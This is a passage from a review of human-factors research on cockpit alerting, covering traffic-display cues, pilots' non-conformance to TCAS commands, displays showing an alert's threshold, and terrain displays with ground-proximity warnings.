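Pankok and Kaber compared two ways of helping pilots judge which of two approaching aircraft would reach them first. Fourteen private and commercial pilots kept a simulated Cessna straight and level while a touch-screen to one side showed two aircraft on collision courses with them. They had to touch the one that would arrive first. In half the scenarios, this was the nearer aircraft. The other half were misleading because the farther aircraft was faster and would arrive first. It was three nautical miles away at 240 knots and would arrive in 45 seconds, while the nearer one was two nautical miles away at 120 knots and would arrive in 60 seconds.

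On some displays, an aircraft's symbol turned from teal to yellow, or began to blink, when the aircraft was 40 seconds from collision. The first symbol to change therefore always belonged to the aircraft that would arrive first.

| | No cue | Colour change | Blinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 6.08 s | 3.68 s | 3.19 s |
| Correct choices in misleading scenarios | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Share of looks at the traffic display | 62% | 57% | 58% |
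| Rated workload (0–100) | 49 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence in the choice (0–100) | 59 | 84 | 83 |

The cues clearly helped, but the overall response times overstate the benefit. In the misleading scenarios, the cue appeared five seconds after the start, and the researchers began timing only then. When the display had neither a cue nor any other addition, they timed from the start. Pilots with a cue therefore had five uncounted seconds to study the traffic. The comparison is fairer in the other scenarios, where the cue was on from the start. Pilots there took 5.01 seconds without a cue, 3.35 with the colour change and 2.76 with blinking, so the cues cut response time by about 1.7 to 2.3 seconds.

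The reduction in looks at the display is less certain. It was not statistically reliable when all trials were combined, but it was in the misleading scenarios, where the share fell from 58 percent to 48 percent with the colour change and 47 percent with blinking. However, pilots knew in advance which cue they would get, so they may have watched their flight instruments until it appeared.

Pankok and Kaber also tested a label giving each aircraft's speed in knots. When there was no cue, the label shortened the average response from 6.54 to 5.61 seconds, though the uneven clock affects this comparison too. The label did not reliably improve accuracy or change rated workload, but it raised confidence from 49 to 68 out of 100. Pankok and Kaber conclude that pilots did not do the division even when they had the speeds. Svensson and colleagues describe a similar effect as an illusion of knowledge,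 in which people feel safer with a lot of information even if they do not use it.

### Doing the operator's calculation or adding another

The cue gave pilots the answer they needed, while the speed label gave them one of the numbers they needed to work it out. This suggests that added information helps when it saves the operator a calculation and takes up attention when it requires another one. The fall in mental demand with Wickens and Morphew's traffic symbols fits this explanation, since they designed the symbols on a similar principle, to show pilots what they would otherwise have to work out. So does the high workload rating for Trujillo's message about the direction of change, which left pilots to estimate how long they had.

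Other results do not fit. The countdown in Trujillo's first experiment made that estimate for the pilots, yet they rated their workload at 40, almost as high as with the direction message. The middle alert level that Wickens and Colcombe tested also took over some of the pilot's work by marking borderline cases, but it still slowed responses. *Experimental Studies of the Effect of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays* (Barhydt, 1997) found that pilots manoeuvred earlier and had fewer separation violations with either computed bands that marked conflicts or uninterpreted information about the other aircraft's intended route.

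These exceptions make more sense if the value of added information depends on whether it settles the operator's next decision. A captain who reads that the cabin-pressure alert will come in seven minutes mainly needs to know whether to descend. A checklist might settle that, but a more exact countdown will not. An amber alert marks a case as doubtful but leaves the pilot to resolve the doubt. The pilot cannot work out another aircraft's intended route by mental arithmetic, however, so it can be worth reading even though the pilot must still compare it with his or her own.

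The speed label seems to have taken little of the pilots' attention because they could easily ignore it with only two aircraft on the screen. Ignoring it would be harder with twenty. Pankok and Kaber think pilots under less time pressure might use the label more.

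## When supporting information makes pilots decide again

Even a display that pilots read quickly can lead them to reconsider the decision behind a command. Amy Pritchett and John Hansman studied this problem at MIT in the 1990s, using simulated landings on parallel runways. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes three of the experiments.

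Conformance means carrying out an alert's command as given and in time, and TCAS depends on it. TCAS chooses a climb or descent on the assumption that the pilot will respond within five seconds, pull up or push over at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, and hold the commanded vertical speed until the command ends. But in a survey that Pritchett and Hansman cite, pilots reported deliberately departing from 24.7 percent of TCAS commands. In another survey, pilots admitted delaying their response to GPWS warnings and manoeuvring less sharply than the procedure required.

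### Airline pilots and TCAS commands

Pilots landing on parallel runways can watch each other in clear weather, but in cloud they rely on controllers to keep them apart. In the 1990s, US controllers could allow independent approaches only if the runways were at least 4,300 feet apart, or 3,000 feet with special radar. Engineers hoped that cockpit equipment would make closer spacing safe, but pilots would have little time to react. With runways 2,000 feet apart, an aircraft that crosses its own approach path at 45 degrees, heading towards its neighbour's, reaches that path 9 to 12 seconds later.

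In the first study, 18 airline pilots each flew 36 simulated approaches in cloud to runways 4,300 feet apart. They averaged 15,200 flying hours and had each received about seven TCAS commands in real flying. On every approach, another aircraft strayed towards theirs. On two-thirds of the approaches, a modified version of TCAS sounded alerts and commanded a climb or descent. On the rest, pilots had only a traffic display and their own judgment.

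Pilots did not conform to TCAS commands in 155 of 382 approaches, or about 40 percent. The commands still influenced them, since without commands their manoeuvres differed from the one TCAS would have chosen in about 75 percent of approaches.

The commands also improved separation. Pilots came within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft less often when TCAS gave commands, even in approaches where they did not follow them exactly. Near misses (defined as passes within 500 feet) were less common when pilots had commands, and even less common when they conformed. However, the reported significance test compares only the two extremes: pilots who conformed to a command, and pilots who had no command and chose a different manoeuvre from TCAS.

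Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in their conference paper of the same title, report that near misses occurred in 4 percent of all approaches, so these comparisons rest on only about 25 events. Pilots also chose whether to conform. A difficult encounter could have led a pilot both to depart from the command and to pass close to the other aircraft, which would make non-conformance look more harmful than it was.

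Slow reactions explain only part of the non-conformance. Pilots reacted within the five-second allowance in 66 percent of approaches, but only 61 percent of those reactions matched the command. Many pilots turned, although TCAS commands only climbs and descents. Pilots who did not conform turned more often than those who did, and the researchers suggest they may have thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

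### Better-liked displays and closer passes

The same study compared several traffic displays. The basic one resembled the TCAS display of the time, a map showing the other aircraft's position and relative height. An enhanced map added both approach paths, drawn as fans, and an enlarged view of the nearby traffic. Another addition showed the traffic on the pilot's main flight instrument, viewed along the approach path.

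Pilots strongly preferred the richer displays. In paired comparisons, they rated the combination of both additions 11 times better than the basic map for giving a clear picture of the traffic. They also made fewer unnecessary escapes with the enhanced map than with the basic one, breaking off fewer approaches while the other aircraft was still flying its normal path and before TCAS had called for any manoeuvre.

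But with the richer displays, pilots' manoeuvres matched TCAS less often, and they had more near misses. Pritchett and Hansman (1996), in *Experimental Study of Collision Detection Schema Used by Pilots*, report that the distributions of reaction times to alerts were essentially identical for all the displays, so the harm seems to have come from what pilots decided to do rather than from slower reactions. In the condition for adding information given earlier, this would raise e, the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid alert, and leave c, the added delay, almost unchanged.

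The comparison of displays covers 130 to 150 approaches per display, but TCAS gave commands in only 382 approaches, or about 96 per display. The comparison therefore seems to include approaches in which pilots had no command to follow. It shows that the richer displays moved pilots' choices away from those of TCAS, but not how often a display led a pilot to override a command.

The pilots often followed their own judgement rather than the system's commands, but they didn't object to commands in principle. When they ranked eight possible roles for an alerting system, they preferred alerts with a suggested or mandatory manoeuvre and ranked fully manual and fully automatic control lowest.

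### Judging danger by sideways distance

Seventeen of the 18 pilots said it was useful to see the other aircraft's approach path, and some added that it freed them from monitoring how fast the aircraft was closing. That comment suggests how pilots could be misled even by a correct display. The path let them easily see how far the other aircraft had strayed to the side, so they may have judged the danger by that distance and neglected the closing speed.

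Pritchett and Hansman looked for this habit in an experiment without automatic alerts. The nineteen participants were two airline crew, four flight instructors, two private licence holders and eleven students with no piloting experience. They used a joystick to keep the wings level in turbulence, and pressed a button when they thought an aircraft approaching a runway 2,000 feet away was blundering towards them. They then chose one of six escape manoeuvres. The simulator calculated how close the aircraft would come with each manoeuvre.

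On average, participants reacted when the other aircraft was 1,346 feet to the side, with a standard deviation of 345 feet. This average hardly changed with the type of intrusion, except for the fastest one. The time remaining varied far more, with some participants reacting 34 seconds before the closest approach and others up to 13 seconds after it. Reactions clustered around a distance rather than a time, which suggests that participants were not judging by time to collision.

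This habit worked for slow intrusions, which participants nearly always noticed in time, but failed when an aircraft flew straight through its own approach path at 45 degrees. In 91 percent of those runs, participants reacted too late for any of the six manoeuvres to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart, and in another 4 percent they reacted only after the near miss.

Some displays in this experiment showed the other aircraft's heading or projected its path 15 seconds ahead, but participants still seemed to judge by distance. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that participants may not have known how badly they were doing, or may not have had time for the extra calculation. Some participants also reacted before any blunder had begun, because a projection jumped about with small changes in the other aircraft's bank.

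Participants' choice of escape manoeuvre was just as uniform. In 91 percent of cases they turned away, with or without a climb. The simulator projected near misses in 23 percent of runs with their chosen manoeuvres, compared with 38 percent for random choices and 43 percent for doing nothing. A good alerting system could still improve considerably on their judgment.

Making these judgments also took attention. The researchers had told participants that keeping the wings level was their main task, but in heavy turbulence participants neglected it while assessing the other aircraft. Checking a TCAS command may similarly take a pilot's attention away from flying, even if the traffic picture is quick to read.

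### Two intruders, one distance

Pritchett and Hansman use two intruding aircraft to show the problem with judging by distance. One will pass safely in front, while the other is closing fast and will collide. A rule that alerts at a fixed sideways distance treats both the same.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose all the aircraft fly at 160 knots (270 feet per second) on approach paths 2,000 feet apart. The rule gives an alert when an intruder is 1,350 feet to the side, about where participants reacted on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, the intruders change heading instantly.

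Intruder A starts 1,500 feet ahead of the pilot's own aircraft and turns 30 degrees towards the pilot's path. It moves sideways at 270 × sin 30°, or 135 feet per second, so it crosses that path after 14.8 seconds. Its forward speed drops to 270 × cos 30°, or 234 feet per second, so it loses 36 feet of its lead every second. By the time it crosses, it has lost 536 feet and is still about 960 feet ahead. The two aircraft never come closer than about 930 feet, so the alert at 1,350 feet is false.

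Intruder B starts 830 feet ahead and turns 45 degrees. It moves sideways at 191 feet per second and crosses after 10.5 seconds, by which time it has lost its whole lead, so the aircraft collide. The rule alerts the pilot only 7 seconds before the collision. If the pilot takes the 5 seconds TCAS allows for a response, 2 seconds remain for the escape manoeuvre to take effect.

Moving the threshold outwards would give more warning of Intruder B. It would also produce more false alerts, because aircraft normally wander a little to either side of their approach paths.

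Better rules take account of closing speed. TCAS estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance between the aircraft by how fast that distance is shrinking. For a prototype rule, Carpenter and Kuchar at MIT simulated many encounters to map where an intruder would be dangerous, given its heading, bank and speed. The rule triggers an alert when the intruder enters the area where the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 1,000 even if the pilot climbs and turns away.

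Pritchett and Hansman compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 1,350 feet in four scenarios for their next experiment:

| Intruder | Fixed-distance rule | MIT rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, on a collision course | Alert 22 s before collision | Alert 17 s before collision |
| Fast, on a collision course | Alert 9 s before collision | Alert 12 s before collision |
| Slow, passing more than 1,000 feet away | Always a false alert | False alert in about 46% of runs |
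| Fast, passing 500 to 600 feet away | Always a false alert | False alert in almost all runs |

The MIT rule alerts later when the intruder is slow, which avoids some false alerts, and earlier when the intruder is fast. A person who judges by distance would therefore tend to think the alert late for a slow intruder and premature for a fast one. Doubting the alert is more dangerous when the intruder is fast, because there is less time to resolve the doubt.

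### Drawing the alert's own threshold

If pilots disagree with an alert because they are using a different rule, a designer could show them the rule that triggers it. Pritchett and Hansman tested this by drawing the alert's threshold on the traffic map. A display has consonance when it agrees with the rule that triggers the alert, and dissonance when it conflicts with that rule, such as when the map shows the fixed-distance threshold but the MIT rule triggers the alert.

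Twelve people took part: three flight instructors, six others with some flying experience and three students with none. The map showed the fixed-distance threshold, the MIT threshold or neither, and the automatic alerts followed one of those two rules or were absent. Each participant flew all four scenarios with each of the nine combinations of map and alerts, for a total of 36 runs. The researchers told them to use their best judgment about when to react and did not require them to obey the alerts.

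Without automatic alerts, participants reacted closer to the time when the displayed rule would have triggered one. This happened with both rules, so displaying a threshold was enough to change people's judgment.

The results with automatic alerts were less clear. Participants responded to MIT alerts soonest when the map showed the MIT threshold, and their reactions were furthest from the alerts when it showed the fixed-distance threshold. The researchers expected this pattern from consonance and dissonance, but it was not statistically significant. With fixed-distance alerts, showing either threshold brought reactions significantly closer to the alert than the plain map did. Even a dissonant display helped in that case, so part of the benefit may come from having any clear boundary to look at.

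Participants described the alerts mostly as evidence to weigh. Six of the twelve said an alert was an additional consideration in a marginal decision. Four said it caught their attention or let them look at the traffic less often. Participants also tended to rate the MIT alerts as too early, though the trend was weak.

*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett's research summary for NASA, reports a larger experiment in which 45 participants each completed 45 runs. It used the same three maps and three alert conditions, with 15 scenarios for each combination. This time the differences between consonant and dissonant displays were statistically significant. Participants' reactions were closest to the MIT rule when both the map and the alert used it, and furthest from it when the MIT rule triggered the alert but the map showed the fixed-distance threshold. Pritchett concludes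 that designers should avoid showing familiar information that can contradict an alert whose logic is better but less intuitive.

Showing the MIT threshold also tended to produce earlier and safer decisions. Showing the fixed-distance threshold had little effect, probably because participants already used a similar rule. Participants agreed with the alert much more closely when the map and the alert both used the fixed-distance rule than when both used the MIT rule. Showing the better MIT rule on the map moved their judgment towards it but did not fully replace their old habit.

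### How far the results reach

Participants in the larger experiment usually reacted after both rules would have triggered, so anything that made them react sooner also brought their timing closer to the MIT rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they learned to apply the rule's logic. Pritchett acknowledges that the drawn threshold may only have prompted earlier reactions. Whether participants learned the logic or just reacted sooner may not matter much for safety in the scenarios she tested, but it would matter in slow encounters where a hasty reaction causes an unnecessary escape.

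On average, participants reacted about five seconds after an automatic alert. TCAS allows for a pilot delay of at most five seconds, so an average of five would mean many late responses. With the fast intruder in the table, a five-second delay would use 5 of the 12 seconds that the MIT rule provides. But the average includes the time participants spent making up their minds, as the researchers had asked. Pritchett mentions a smaller project to measure how quickly people react when they must follow the alerts exactly. Comparing the two results would show how much of the five seconds participants spent deciding again.

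The same instruction limits what the threshold experiments can show about conformance. Participants who waited after an alert were not disobeying anyone, so the experiments measure agreement with an alert more than willingness to obey it. An airline crew with training and a mandatory procedure might respond quite differently. *Effects of displays on pilot conformance to automatic alerts* (Vándor and Pritchett, 1998) likewise found that displays and alerts affected when participants decided a situation was hazardous.

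Many of the participants were not pilots, and the 12-person experiment included no airline crew. Pritchett and Hansman found no reliable difference between pilots and non-pilots among the 19 people in the experiment without alerts. They suggest that airline flying had not taught pilots this task. The students are therefore reasonable stand-ins for pilots when judging distances on a map, but much less so when deciding whether to trust TCAS, where experience of real alerts could matter a lot.

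The first study is the only one of these experiments that measured whether airline pilots carried out commands. Unusually, another aircraft strayed towards the pilots on every approach, so they had good reason to watch the traffic and form a plan before the alert. A crew surprised by its first real encounter in years might follow the command because it has no plan, or might hesitate longer. TCAS was also not designed for such close approaches, so some of the pilots' doubts about it may have been reasonable.

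### Why pilots check commands

Pilots can feel that they should check an alerting system without completely distrusting it. Pritchett and Hansman (1997) discuss several reasons for this in their symposium paper *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*.

A pilot may fear that the system will miss a danger or command too weak a response. Hazards are rare, so pilots seldom see the system respond correctly to one, and a single failure could kill everyone on board. This fear can lead pilots to act before the alert or to exaggerate the commanded manoeuvre. False alerts make pilots worry instead that the command is unnecessary, which encourages them to wait for confirmation.

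Pilots may also have information that the system lacks. They may see the other aircraft through the windscreen, or have heard on the radio that it is about to level off. In those cases, departing from the command can be the better choice. But a pilot looking at a traffic display may feel just as well informed when the display leaves out something important.

Pilots who trust their own reasoning more than the computer's are likely to check or ignore its commands, while those who feel unsure of themselves are more likely to follow them. Pritchett and Hansman think conformance may have been highest with the basic traffic map because it gave pilots too little information to feel confident about a different manoeuvre. The speed label in Pankok and Kaber's experiment raised pilots' confidence without reliably improving their accuracy.

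Conformance rates probably understate how often pilots check commands. A pilot who follows a command may have trusted it at once, or may have worked through the whole problem and reached the same answer. Both count as conformance, but the second pilot has done the work the command was supposed to save, perhaps taking several seconds. Checking also makes it harder for engineers to predict the outcome when they certify the equipment, because they know the computer's rule but not the one each pilot will apply.

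### The case for showing the basis of an alert

Pritchett and Hansman see several problems with the remedy of making commands mandatory and removing any information that might lead a pilot to question them. The pilot could no longer correct a faulty command, and crews might not accept such a reduced role. Designers also cannot block every other source of information, since a pilot without a traffic display can still listen to the radio and, in clear weather, look out the window.

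*A Pilot's View* (Hanson, 2000) describes the FAA's policy at the time for parallel approaches that controllers monitored with special radar. Pilots had to turn off TCAS's commands and keep only its traffic alerts, because the FAA did not want them manoeuvring on their own so close to other aircraft. This left the controller as the only source of commands.

A designer can also reduce disagreement by choosing commands that pilots are inclined to accept. The prototype systems for parallel approaches always command the same climbing turn away from the intruder, which is close to what most participants chose for themselves. Pilots might still question whether the alert was necessary, but they would have less reason to question the manoeuvre. However, a standard manoeuvre sometimes needs an earlier and less certain alert than a manoeuvre fitted to the situation would.

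Pritchett and Hansman prefer to show the pilot the basis of the alert. The computer would display the result of its calculation, such as the predicted level of danger, together with the threshold it uses. A pilot checking the alert could then see at a glance whether the intruder had crossed the threshold. This should help the pilot agree more quickly when the alert is right. If the pilot had information that the system lacked, the display would show which part of the system's logic to question.

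A consonant display shows pilots the same comparison that the computer has made, including the closing speed, which they find hard to work out. The enhanced traffic map added data that pilots could use to make their own decision, but it emphasised sideways distance, which is a poor guide to danger. With a consonant display, pilots may still decide again, but they should reach the computer's answer more often and with less effort.

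The approach works only if pilots can understand the alert's logic quickly. They can easily do this with a fixed line on a map. The MIT threshold is harder to follow because its shape changes every second with the intruder's heading, bank and speed. Pritchett and Hansman warn that these changes could distract pilots from the instruments they need for landing, and do not claim to have found the best way to draw the threshold. Even with the threshold on the screen, participants in the 12-person experiment reacted too late in some hazardous encounters.

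More capable systems may use rules with too many variables to draw. Designers could show a simplified threshold, but it will sometimes disagree with the real one and bring back the dissonance it was meant to remove. They could also design the rule so that pilots can understand it, perhaps giving up some accuracy. Where neither is possible, Pritchett and Hansman suggest that the difficulty may limit the use of alerting systems, and so the kinds of operation that depend on them.

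## Terrain displays before and during a ground warning

A crew can consult a terrain display long before a ground warning or during one. The strongest experimental results concern crews who noticed the ground before any warning sounded.

### Ten crews sent towards high ground

In August 1997, ten European airline crews each spent a day in a simulator at NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory. The experiment, which de Muynck and Khatwa (1999) describe in *Flight simulator evaluation of the safety benefits of terrain awareness and warning*, tested two additions to the older GPWS equipment, a terrain map on the navigation display and predictive alerting like that of TAWS. Five crews had predictive alerting on every run, and the other five had only the GPWS alerts. Each crew flew 14 runs, some with the map and some without, for a total of 140.

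All the runs were in poor visibility, mostly among the mountains around Mexico City and Innsbruck. The map stayed on throughout, but the researchers told crews to use it only for awareness, not to navigate or guide an escape. If a warning sounded, crews had to climb at once at maximum performance.

In 60 ordinary flights, every crew stayed safe with or without the map. Differences appeared when the controller, who was part of the experiment, directed aircraft towards rising ground. In one scenario, the crew was returning to Mexico City after an engine failure. In the other, the controller took them off the published arrival route. Each crew flew one scenario with the map and the other without it.

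| Scenario | Safe runs with the map | Safe runs without the map |
|---|---|---|
| Return after engine failure | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| Arrival off the published route | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Crews with the map saw the high ground ahead and asked for a different heading. Of the three crews who had an engine failure and no map, one flew towards a mountain without noticing it, and the researchers stopped the run. Another passed close to the mountain because they trusted the controller. The third refused the heading.

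The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the aircraft had a collision or came close enough to the ground to set off an alert, so the comparison depends partly on which alerts each crew could receive. On the arrival, all three unsafe runs were by crews with predictive alerting, who received an amber caution and asked for a new clearance. The four crews without predictive alerting could not have received that caution, so some of them may have come just as close to the ground in a run that counted as safe.

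The sample is also small. Five crews did better with the map, five did equally well both times and none did worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 on a sign test. The crews knew that the study was about terrain, and De Muynck and Khatwa think this probably contributed to the safe outcomes, since crews often refused descents and asked for new headings.

### No warnings in the runs with the map

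None of those ten runs with the map produced a predictive alert, and five of them could not have, because the crews had only the GPWS alerts. The runs are good evidence that a map can keep crews out of an emergency. But no crew heard a warning with the map in view, so the runs don't show whether the map would speed up the climb by confirming the danger or delay it while the pilots look.

On another arrival into Mexico City, the researchers gave crews a wrong altimeter setting, so the aircraft was lower than its instruments showed. The basic GPWS sounded a "too low, terrain" warning in five of the ten runs, including some with the full equipment, and the crews flew the standard climb. But de Muynck and Khatwa do not report how quickly crews climbed with and without the map. In a similar scenario at Innsbruck, no alert sounded, and none of the ten crews noticed the wrong setting.

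The pilots valued the map mainly for its help before an alert. They rated their awareness of the terrain much higher with it (p < 0.001), and all of them said it reduced the work of keeping clear of the ground. Predictive alerting did not reliably change the awareness ratings, which the researchers explain by saying that the map left little for the alerts to add. The pilots still wanted predictive alerting as an extra margin of safety.

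### Wrong mountains, clutter and navigating by the map

In 20 runs, the researchers put errors into the terrain database. For a departure from Mexico City, they moved a mountain that stands about five nautical miles north of the runway so that the map showed it under the departure route. None of the ten crews noticed, although they also had a paper chart that showed the terrain correctly. For an arrival, the map showed the ground beside the route 2,000 feet too high. Six crews noticed the high ground, and four made no remark or saw no conflict. Crews missed the error in 14 of the 20 runs.

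That figure combines two different failures. On the departure, crews missed a mismatch between the chart and the map. They had no procedure for checking the map before take-off, and they had some reason to trust the published route because departures towards high ground are normal at some airports. On the arrival, the map appeared to show a danger, and the four crews who did not react said afterwards that they felt comfortable with their clearance. These four crews might also have failed to react to a real mountain. Four other crews refused the descent or climbed, which was sensible given what the map showed, even though it was wrong.

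A map error that hides terrain could do far more harm than one that shows terrain where there is none. If the map shows a mountain in the wrong place, its true position may look clear, and a crew steering by the map could fly into it. This is one reason crews are told not to navigate by the map. From what the pilots said to each other and did next, the researchers inferred that at least two used it anyway to steer away from high ground during the engine failure. Many pilots said the map was so compelling that it would be easy to navigate by it when they were busy.

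Many pilots also worried that terrain data would clutter the display close to the airport and hide navigation information they needed for landing. During some approaches, pilots found the shading for ground below the aircraft distracting. Several wanted the map to show only ground higher than the aircraft, but they would then no longer see how the terrain was changing as they climbed or descended. The terrain map also replaced the weather radar display, which pilots considered essential in bad weather among mountains.

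These complaints are about an attention cost, but the study did not measure what pilots missed because of it. The two pilots who navigated by the map provide better evidence that the map can change what a busy crew does, and following it took them away from the mountains.

### Three crews who kept descending

Each crew also received a false GPWS terrain warning on an approach to Innsbruck in cloud, shortly before they reached the minimum descent altitude. Seven crews climbed at once, as the procedure required. Three continued down to the minimum altitude. They explained that the aircraft was steady on its path at the right speed and that their terrain clearance seemed satisfactory.

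They were right, and they were watching their instruments closely. But de Muynck and Khatwa cite several fatal accidents in which crews kept descending after valid warnings, possibly because earlier nuisance alerts had made them trust the warnings less. Obeying the false warning at Innsbruck also carried a risk, because the published escape route included a difficult 180-degree turn among the mountains.

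A terrain map might encourage a crew to continue by making their position look safe. The experiment neither supports nor refutes this, because the researchers do not say which display the three crews had. It shows that airline crews sometimes check a warning against other evidence before acting, even when the procedure is to climb first.

### Maps that pilots overlook

A map can prevent an emergency only if pilots look at it and act on what they see. *Terrain Display Alternatives* (Bud, Stearns and Mengert, 1998) describes four experiments with general aviation pilots at the US government's Volpe Center. In one, twelve pilots flew a simulated trip to Albany, New York, at 3,000 feet in turbulence. The controller sent them around bad weather, reported losing radar contact and cleared them direct to Albany without changing their altitude. The minimum altitude for clearing obstacles on the new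 route was 5,500 feet.

Four pilots had only a paper chart, four also had an electronic map showing terrain and navigation information, and four had an electronic map showing only terrain. Two pilots, both with the terrain-only map, noticed the conflict, but too late to avoid the ground. A third pilot with that map saw the high terrain but said he would not question the controller.

The navigation information may have made the hills harder to notice, but the evidence for this is weak. Two of the four pilots with the terrain-only map noticed the conflict, compared with none of the four with the fuller map. With groups this small, that difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43, Fisher's exact test). The pilots with the terrain-only map were also much younger, averaging 38 years against 62. The two who noticed the conflict said they had been wondering why the researchers had given them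 a map showing only terrain, and that they would not otherwise have thought about terrain at all.

Bud and colleagues conclude that drawing pilots' attention to the map may matter more than how the map presents information. They cite a study by Kuchar and Hansman in which pilots seldom recognised that a controller was directing them into terrain. Once the pilots knew that the controller could be wrong, they recognised far more of the conflicts if they had a contour map. The NLR crews were probably in a similar state of mind, because they expected trouble with terrain.

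NASA researchers took more care to keep the hazard unexpected. In *Flight Simulator Evaluation of Synthetic Vision Display Concepts to Prevent Controlled Flight* (Arthur, Prinzel and colleagues, 2004), 16 pilots each flew 22 approaches and departures at a mountain airport in Colorado. The flight guidance led into the ground only on the last departure. Every pilot had a TAWS terrain map and a side view of the terrain on the navigation display. Twelve also had synthetic vision, a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead, on their primary flight display.

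All twelve pilots with synthetic vision noticed the danger and avoided it. All four without it had what the researchers classed as a controlled-flight-into-terrain event, even though they had the map. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the synthetic vision displays also used different guidance symbols, which may have contributed. Pilots have to look at the primary flight display to fly the aircraft, so they could see the terrain there without searching for it separately. That would explain how a display that shows more could take less effort to use.

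### Dense maps and the time to read them

Eight of the pilots from the Albany experiment then compared twelve map designs for how useful each would be in alerting a pilot to terrain in a situation like the one they had flown. The favourite, which had solid colours, navigation information and contours every 500 feet, averaged 3.65 on a scale from 1 (most preferred) to 17. The least popular averaged 13.34 and had only outlines, with contours every 2,000 feet and no navigation information.

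The pilots wanted terrain and navigation information together, although all four who had flown with such a map missed the hills. They were judging still pictures with no time limit and with terrain already on their minds, and extra detail is more useful to someone who has decided to look. Their preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but designers cannot rely on pilots' preferences to predict whether a busy pilot will spot a hazard.

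The last Volpe experiment added a prompt, which made it more like a real warning. Six pilots flew with a blank screen. Every two to five minutes the word "alert" flashed twice on a red background, and then a map appeared. The pilots had to decide from the map whether to turn, climb, do both or do nothing, and press the matching button. Half of the 288 alerts were false. The maps had low, medium or high density, and the densest included navigation information.

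Pilots took 5.5 seconds on average to respond (median 4.6, standard deviation 4.18). Their response times and accuracy did not differ reliably with map density, but six pilots are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The average response would fit within the 12 seconds that the pilot in the earlier ridge example had after a warning, but a response two standard deviations longer than average would take almost 14 seconds. The pilots were also expecting alerts and did not have to fly an escape.

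They were right about 81 percent of the time. They correctly identified about 76 percent of false alerts but chose "No Action" for about 14 percent of the alerts that needed action. That 14 percent is far above the limit of 8 in 10,000 that the earlier calculation gave for a 30-second time budget.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in a real cockpit. Bud and colleagues traced about half of the errors to problems such as a pilot basing his answer on a turn he was about to make, so the true rate of wrongful rejections may be much lower. More importantly, the pilots had no command to follow and had to work out the answer from the map, whereas a crew with TAWS hears "pull up" and may look at the map only to confirm it. The experiment tested how well pilots decide from a map in a few seconds, so it doesn't show how often a map would lead them to reject a command.

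### What warning systems have recorded

Honeywell's warning equipment records data from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell analyzed these records from more than 18 million flights. When pilots responded, their most common response time was two seconds, whatever the type of alert. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) also presents data from Honeywell, which IATA has not verified.

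The Volpe pilots needed a median of more than four seconds to interpret a map. Pilots who raise the nose within two seconds have probably not stopped to analyse the terrain, although they may have studied it earlier.

The records end after ten seconds, so a pilot who examined the map for twelve seconds before climbing would look the same as one who never climbed. Honeywell counted any increase in pitch of more than 1.4 degrees as a response. Two-thirds of the alerts for excessive descent came below 200 feet, where pilots often raise the nose to land, so some apparent responses may have been ordinary landings. The records also omit the weather, and in clear daylight many crews may have had no need to respond.

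IATA also reports that neither pilot had selected the terrain display before 65 percent of terrain awareness alerts. One pilot had selected it before 33 percent, and both before only 2 percent. This could be because the display prevents alerts, as it seemed to at NLR, or because crews seldom select it on any flight. Judging between these explanations would require the rate of use on flights without alerts. Neither account compares response times with the display on and off. Ishihara advises that at least one pilot select it.

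### When the map and the alert share an error

The same records show that database errors are common. According to IATA, the destination runway was missing from the database in 44 percent of terrain awareness alerts, often because the operator had not installed the latest version. Honeywell issues a new version every 56 days. Other alerts came from errors in the aircraft's calculated position or from terrain data that was wrong or too coarse. Premature descents and flight towards terrain accounted for only a few percent of alerts.

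The UK Civil Aviation Authority also found that most terrain warnings were false. FlightGlobal reports that the regulator estimated seven false alarms for every genuine warning, which would make about 88 percent of warnings false. The regulator feared that false alarms would make crews slower to react to genuine warnings.

Many alerts are false, but crews often cannot use the terrain display to check them quickly, because it uses the same terrain database and calculated position as the predictive alerts. If the database contains a mountain that does not exist, the computer may give a false warning and also draw the mountain on the display. If the calculated position is two miles off, the display will also show the aircraft in the wrong place. In these cases, a crew that checks the warning against the display spends time and becomes more convinced that the warning is right.

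The crew needs evidence from a source other than the map, such as a chart, the radio altimeter or a ground-based navigation aid. Collecting it takes longer than glancing at the map, so it is practical before a warning but rarely after one. The map can still help with some false alerts, such as when it shows low ground all around and a faulty radio altimeter has triggered a GPWS warning. Even then, the crew would have to be sure that the map was right and the altimeter wrong.

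### Accidents since terrain displays became common

Accident statistics cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the alerts, because TAWS introduced both. IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) covers 47 accidents from 2008 to 2017, of which 42 were fatal. It lists poor adherence to standard procedures or failure to cross-check them as a contributing factor in 56 percent of the accidents with enough data to classify. That category covers procedures throughout the flight, so the figure is not the share of crews who responded badly to a warning.

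More recent concern is about business aviation. In 2026 the US business aviation association NBAA said that airline accidents involving controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) had fallen 98 percent over two decades, and credited TAWS. It also counted 38 such accidents among business and other turbine aircraft between 2017 and 2025, with 114 deaths. Richard Meikle, who leads its working group on the problem, said that response rates to alerts were "generally quite poor". In AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents*, he calls crew response to warnings the main limitation.

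If he is right, a better map would not solve the problem by itself, although a crew that used one earlier might never trigger the warning. The reasons for the poor response rates are still unclear. Some crews may be reading the map or questioning the alert, while others may be able to see the ground or may have stopped paying attention because false alerts are frequent. NBAA has started a survey on why pilots do or don't comply.

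### Minutes ahead and seconds ahead

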